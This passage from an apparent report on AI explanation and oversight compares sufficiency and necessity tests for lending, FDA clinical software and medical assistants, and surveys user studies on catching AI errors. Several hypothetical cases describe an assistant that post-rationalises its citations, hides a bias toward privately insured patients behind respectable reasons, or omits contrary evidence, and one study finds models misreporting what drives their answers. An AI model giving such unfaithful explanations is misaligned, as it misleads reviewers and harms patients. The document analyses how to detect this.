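| Total | 130 | 65 | 101 | 36 | 99 | 34 |

The applicant lost points on every factor, but no single loss was necessary for the refusal. A perfect score for either payment history or debt would raise the total to only 83, and a perfect score for any of the other three factors would add even less. The notice can list four real reasons, and an applicant who completely fixes only one of them will still be refused. All five low scores would pass Wright's NESS test, so the test would not help the lender choose among them.

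The choice of method matters if the lender lists only two reasons, which the commentary allows because it sets no required number. The applicant falls furthest below applicants who just passed on payment history and debt. Perfect scores on both would give 101 points and reverse the refusal, so this pair is jointly necessary for the refusal. The pair is also sufficient for it, because the applicant would get only 94 points even with perfect scores on the other three factors.

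Compared with all applicants, the applicant's largest shortfalls are in debt and length of residence. These two shortfalls are also sufficient for the refusal, since perfect scores on everything else would give only 98 points. But they are not necessary, because if the applicant fixed both completely, the total would be 97 and the lender would still refuse. The applicant might reasonably feel misled, although the lender chose the reasons by an accepted method. Even a short list must include every factor that was a principal reason, and someone could argue that payment history was one here.

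Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. In many machine-learning models, though, the effect of debt may depend on income, much as the effect of kidney function on a drug dose depended on body weight. The lender then needs another way to divide the result among factors, such as Shapley values. For a simple points system, Shapley values measured against the average applicant rank the factors in the same order as the second method. For a more complex model, it is less clear what counts as "substantially similar" results.

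### Software that advises clinicians

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from this regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that health professionals can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, so an assistant that interprets a heart trace directly would not qualify. The law requires software to allow independent review only if it is to qualify for this exemption, so the requirement doesn't apply to all medical AI.

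The FDA published final, nonbinding guidance on the exemption in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. The 2022 version recommended that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and its validation results. It also recommended telling the clinician about missing or unexpected patient data. Independent review remains a condition of the exemption after the revision because the law itself requires it.

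The wording mainly requires evidence that is sufficient for a reader. A doctor must be able to reach her own view of the recommendation from what she sees and what she knows. "Basis" could also mean the grounds the software actually used, and the advice to describe its logic partly supports that reading. But a general description of a model does not show what determined the recommendation for a particular patient. If the assistant's citations are post-rationalised, the doctor could review a dose properly without learning where it came from.

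### Which demands can existing tests check?

Erasure tests and counterfactual edits could provide evidence of compliance with several of these provisions, though none of them requires a company to use either.

| Demand | A suitable test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B: factors actually scored | Change factors one at a time and in groups, then rerun the system | What a loan officer considered |
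| *Dun & Bradstreet*: effect of different data | Rerun the system with edited personal data | Whether the person can understand and challenge the result |
| Article 86: role of the AI system | Withhold its output in randomly chosen cases and compare the decisions | Whether it changed one particular decision |
| FDA: independent review | Show clinicians only the stated basis and record their conclusions | Whether the software relied on that basis |

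Compliance with Regulation B is easiest to check when the lender uses a points system, because anyone with access can recalculate the shortfalls. Pawar and colleagues found that a language model's explanation may leave out details that affected the decision more than some it includes, so a lender shouldn't rely on the reasons the model gives. If a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person reviewed. Records may show which documents a loan officer opened without showing which ones affected the decision.

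The CJEU's suggestion is also straightforward to test for someone who can run the scoring system, which CK could not. The operator that refused her relied on another company's assessment. Editing the credit data would show how that assessment changes, but the final result also depends on how the operator uses it, so a tester would need access to both the scoring system and the operator's decision process.

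The AI system's role under Article 86 is harder to test because a loan officer who has seen the recommendation can't decide the same case afresh. A bank could compare groups of similar cases with and without the system's advice. Like Pearl's probabilities, the resulting average effect would not show what would have happened to a particular applicant.

Palacios and colleagues ran a test of independent review similar to the one in the table. When their Cedar system was wrong, at least one of the two specialists usually repeated its mistake. To show that clinicians can review its recommendations independently, a developer would need to include wrong recommendations in the test, also give the clinicians the full record, and count how many errors they catch.

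## Which property matters most to someone reviewing a high-stakes recommendation?

A doctor who receives a recommendation has to decide whether to follow it, often within minutes. Later, someone else may have to challenge the decision, find out why it went wrong or check the whole system for bias. Researchers hold three main positions on whether these people most need sufficient or necessary evidence.

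### Sufficiency first

On this view, a doctor reviewing advice to admit a patient needs evidence that is sufficient for *her* to conclude that admission is right. What the patient needs doesn't depend on how the model works, so findings that justify admission do so even if the assistant picked its answer at random. She can also use the skills she already has to check whether the findings justify admission, without running the model again.

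Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help a person verify the answer. Their main example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way out and highlights a route. Finding a route can take a long time, but anyone can quickly follow a highlighted one, however the AI found it. They call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" here, and say that even an unfaithful explanation is good enough for a single decision if it allows verification.

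An explanation of the model's reasoning can still expose an obvious mistake, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps, because an AI often makes mistakes for plausible reasons, and even when its reason is clearly bad, its answer may be right, so the person still has to solve the problem from scratch.

They limit the argument to individual decisions and say explanations of a model's reasoning may be more useful for debugging and audits. Some decisions are also hard to verify. For example, nobody can check today whether a defendant will reoffend.

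### Necessity first

The opposing view is that a reviewer who finds good evidence for an answer has learned only that good evidence exists. The record of a patient with chest pain usually contains something that supports admission, so an assistant that favoured privately insured patients could nearly always cite a respectable reason for admitting them. Reading that reason more carefully would not expose the preference, but changing the insurance entry and running the assistant again might.

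Similar tests can expose other problems. If an assistant gives the same drug dose after someone changes the dose in the cited guideline, the guideline may not have influenced its answer. If it still advises admission when every finding is normal, its advice probably didn't depend on the findings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) states the premise behind this position, that a faithful explanation should show a reader what would change the model's behaviour.

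The reviewer can't just ask the model what would change its answer, though. In the same paper, models trained to explain their own behaviour made confident, specific claims about what would change it. These claims were often wrong, and stronger AI models made worse predictions after reading them. The necessity-first position therefore depends on editing the evidence and rerunning the system.

### It depends on the task

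The third position is that people with different tasks need different tests:

| Task | What the person has to find out | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a recommendation | Whether the action is right in this case | Compare the stated evidence with the full record |
| Contesting a decision | Whether the facts were correct, and what would have changed the result | Edit the disputed facts, one at a time and together |
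| Auditing for bias | Whether an improper factor affects decisions | Edit that factor in many cases |
| Investigating an error | What led the model to the wrong answer | Remove the suspected items, then check whether they alone reproduce the error |

Fok and Weld partly accept this position, since they treat audits as a separate use of explanations. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) found that preferences also vary with the situation. Its 17 participants preferred causal explanations of a smart home's behaviour when short of time, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem. The study is small and measures preferences in a low-stakes setting, so it supports the idea only weakly.

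One objection to leaving necessity tests to an auditor is that reviewers often have several tasks at once. Where there is no auditor, the doctor who approves an admission may also be the only person in a position to notice that the assistant is biased.

### Testing the positions on the chest-pain case

Suppose the assistant wrongly advises sending a patient home and cites a guideline that allows this after a normal blood test. The guideline applies only to blood taken at least three hours after the pain began, and this patient's was taken after one. A doctor who reads the conditions will see that the guideline doesn't support the advice, but a hurried one may not. Deleting the guideline changes the assistant's answer, so the citation passes the necessity test even though the advice could harm the patient.

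In another version, the assistant correctly advises admission, but only because the patient has private insurance. It cites an abnormal blood test, which the doctor considers sufficient reason to admit the patient, so she approves. This patient is not harmed, but the assistant might send home an uninsured patient with the same results. Editing the insurance entry exposes the problem, because the assistant's confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.40.

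The same edit can fail to reveal the bias in other patients. If the assistant recommends admitting anyone who has either private insurance or two abnormal tests, a patient with both will receive the same advice after the edit because insurance is redundant evidence. The bias is visible only in patients with fewer than two abnormal tests.

Redundancy can also make good advice look suspicious. In the original case, the heart trace also supported admission, so a tester who removed only the blood test might call the citation decorative, even though a doctor would be right to accept it. The redundancy benefits the patient, because admission would still be justified if the laboratory had mixed up the blood samples.

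### Contrary evidence that the assistant leaves out

Omissions are the hardest failure to detect. Suppose the assistant advises admitting a patient because of a raised blood test result, but doesn't mention a note elsewhere in the record saying that the patient has kidney disease and that the result has been this high for years. The note considerably weakens the case for admission.

Testing whether the cited blood test is sufficient or necessary does not reveal the note elsewhere in the record. The blood test seems sufficient to a doctor who sees nothing else, but a conclusion that follows from part of a record may not follow from the whole. The blood test may also be both sufficient and necessary for the assistant to reach its recommendation. A tester could delete the note to see whether the recommendation changes, but would first have to find it in the full record. If the assistant had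 ignored the note, deleting it would change nothing, so the test could not distinguish the note from an irrelevant entry.

Fok and Weld describe the same problem with an AI that judges a film review. The AI wrongly labels the review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlights may mislead the reader even if they show exactly what the model relied on. In a variation on the maze, the AI has to pick which of three exits has the shortest route. Fok and Weld expect that showing a route to the recommended exit would not help much, but that showing the shortest routes to all three would.

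A reviewer approving a single recommendation should put sufficiency for the reader first, as long as she judges it against the full record, because this check is the most likely to protect her patient. An auditor looking for bias should put necessity for the model first, because a correct recommendation based on an improper factor can pass every check of sufficiency for the reader.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

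Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies of people making decisions with AI advice. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing only the AI's answer and confidence had the same benefit. The pattern fits the theory very well, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published.

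Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran experiments with 1,626 people, who classified beer and book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do well just by agreeing with it. On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted evidence for the answer reached 88%.

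Although the totals were similar, explanations made people more accurate on the beer reviews and the law questions when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes were easy to spot.

Another version also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. In a pilot study, this reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but it also helped them less when the AI was right. Showing the contrary evidence only when the AI was unsure made people agree with the AI less in those cases, but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing counter-explanations when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in almost all settings.

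Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of supporting material. They asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Each person had the full article, three retrieved passages or an AI-written explanation:

| What people saw | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (approximate) |
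|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The last column follows from the two before it if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw explanations were significantly worse at catching errors. They accepted almost every answer, which had little effect on their overall accuracy because most answers were right. A reviewer's main job is to catch the wrong answers, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of her performance.

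The researchers told the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes argued against the wrong ones instead. The result is therefore stronger evidence against one-sided explanations than against explanations in general. When answers contained a list or a summary, people who had the full article were also more accurate overall than people who had explanations.

### Counterfactuals compared with sufficient conditions

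Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested both kinds of explanation in one experiment. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, with six levels or kinds of AI help. One group saw "anchors", rules that give a sufficient condition for the model's answer. When an application meets the rule, the model gives the same answer at least 95% of the time. Another saw counterfactuals, altered applications that would have received the opposite answer. The researchers chose the applications so that the AI was wrong about three of the eight.

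Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy at the study's threshold of 0.01, although counterfactuals came close (p = 0.015). An unplanned analysis linked counterfactuals to better decisions, and its estimates suggest that almost all the benefit came when the AI was wrong. If this holds up, it would be a good reason to show reviewers counterfactuals, but people found them harder to understand than charts of each factor's importance. The AI's stated confidence had a clearer effect. High confidence more than tripled the odds that people agreed with its answer.

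Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured whether explanations helped 32 students predict a model's answers about film reviews and people's incomes. Anchors improved their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on reviews and 5.0 on incomes. Showing edits that would reverse the model's answer lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on reviews and raised it by 5.3 on incomes. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the margins of error were about 9 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The students' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them.

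Counterfactual explanations may help people more with making their own decisions than with predicting the model's. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared explanations for an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some people read the counterfactual explanation that a man would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach, while others read the causal explanation that he was under the limit because he had drunk on a full stomach.

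In the first experiment, 177 people rated the counterfactuals as more helpful but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. In the second, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or, in a less familiar version of the task, handle a chemical. Counterfactuals led to more accurate decisions on average, although the "because" explanations worked better for six of the 16 cases. Neither experiment cleanly tests necessity against sufficiency because, as *Features of Explainability* (2022) notes, a causal explanation may cite a cause that was necessary or one that was merely sufficient.

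A counterfactual's effect may also depend on what else people can see. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals that gave a range of values made people rely on the AI more when they could see all the relevant features, but not when the researchers hid key ones.

### Citations and reasoning in medicine

Doctors can follow wrong advice even when it comes without evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

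*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that doctors were less likely to resist wrong recommendations when they judged the accompanying citations to be supportive. The paper argues that displaying the citations made a wrong answer look well grounded, and it does not blame the doctors' judgement of them. This is a serious problem for the view that sufficiency matters most if the doctor sees only the sources the system chose to show.

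Other experiments suggest that sources can help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. But in a study with 26 users, *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool that links the claims in an AI's answer to evidence in research papers, lowered trust in the language model without significantly changing how much users relied on it.

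A doctor may also see the model's written reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some had no AI help, and the rest saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The table shows how often they followed it, with a range where the rate depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct:

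| Format of the advice | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists with no help and 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors. Their figures support this only when reasoning is compared with the list of five, because doctors who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis.

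Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format.

When the top suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw the list of five followed it more often, which is surprising because alternatives might be expected to make them more careful. Each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so a few difficult cases could explain much of the difference. Even so, a list of alternatives does not seem a good substitute for the findings that count against a diagnosis.

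### The reviewer's time and the cost of repeated runs

People defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Saving a reviewer time can therefore make her more careful, but she may also see less of the evidence. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking 100 answers would take about 76 minutes with full articles and 42 minutes with AI explanations, but a reviewer using the explanations would miss about ten more of the 30 errors.

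Irons and colleagues recommend retrieved passages for simple answers and the full source for complex ones. This seems sensible, but they retrieved the passages that best matched the wording of the answer. This kind of search could easily miss the note about kidney disease, which may share few words with advice to admit someone with chest pain. A system could run a second search for reasons *not* to admit the patient, but the doctor would still need access to the full record.

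Necessity tests take less of the reviewer's attention but more computation. For a record with 20 entries, removing each entry once takes 20 runs, and removing every pair takes another 190. If the model's answers vary, the tester might sample each version 50 times, as Matton and colleagues did in their tests of explanations, which would bring the total to 10,500 runs. A doctor who suspects one factor could run far fewer tests. Someone would also have to check that the edited records are realistic.

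Automatic warnings take time to follow up too. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of the evidence on legal AI, describes a test of tools that look for incorrect citations in legal briefs. The tool that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. A lawyer who checked only the flagged citations would spend much of that time on correct ones and still miss about one error in six.

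### Reviewing one case and auditing a system

Testing a single case is also unlikely to reveal bias. Suppose insurance changes the assistant's advice for 5% of patients. A doctor who edits the insurance entry in one randomly chosen record has a 95% chance of seeing no change, while an auditor who edits it in 200 records can expect about ten changes. The auditor would also have to rerun the unedited records to see how often the advice changes by chance, and include borderline patients, because strong medical evidence can hide the effect in clearer cases.

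A doctor can learn from an audit how far to trust the assistant before she looks at the evidence, but not whether to admit a particular patient. Fok and Weld argue that relying on an AI is appropriate when it is expected to do better than the person would, even if its answer turns out to be wrong. The doctor can judge this only if she knows how well the assistant performs on cases like hers.

A doctor deciding whether to change her mind needs to know how often the system is right when it disagrees with her. Overall accuracy is not enough, because a system could be right about 90% of all patients but only half of those on whom they disagree. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* recommends reporting results separately for cases in which the doctor and the system disagree and for cases in which the system is wrong.

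Case reviews can also help auditors decide where to look. If a doctor notices that a cited guideline doesn't apply to her patient, an auditor can search for other patients whose recommendations cite the same guideline. The auditor can then change the time of the blood sample in their records to see whether the assistant takes timing into account at all.
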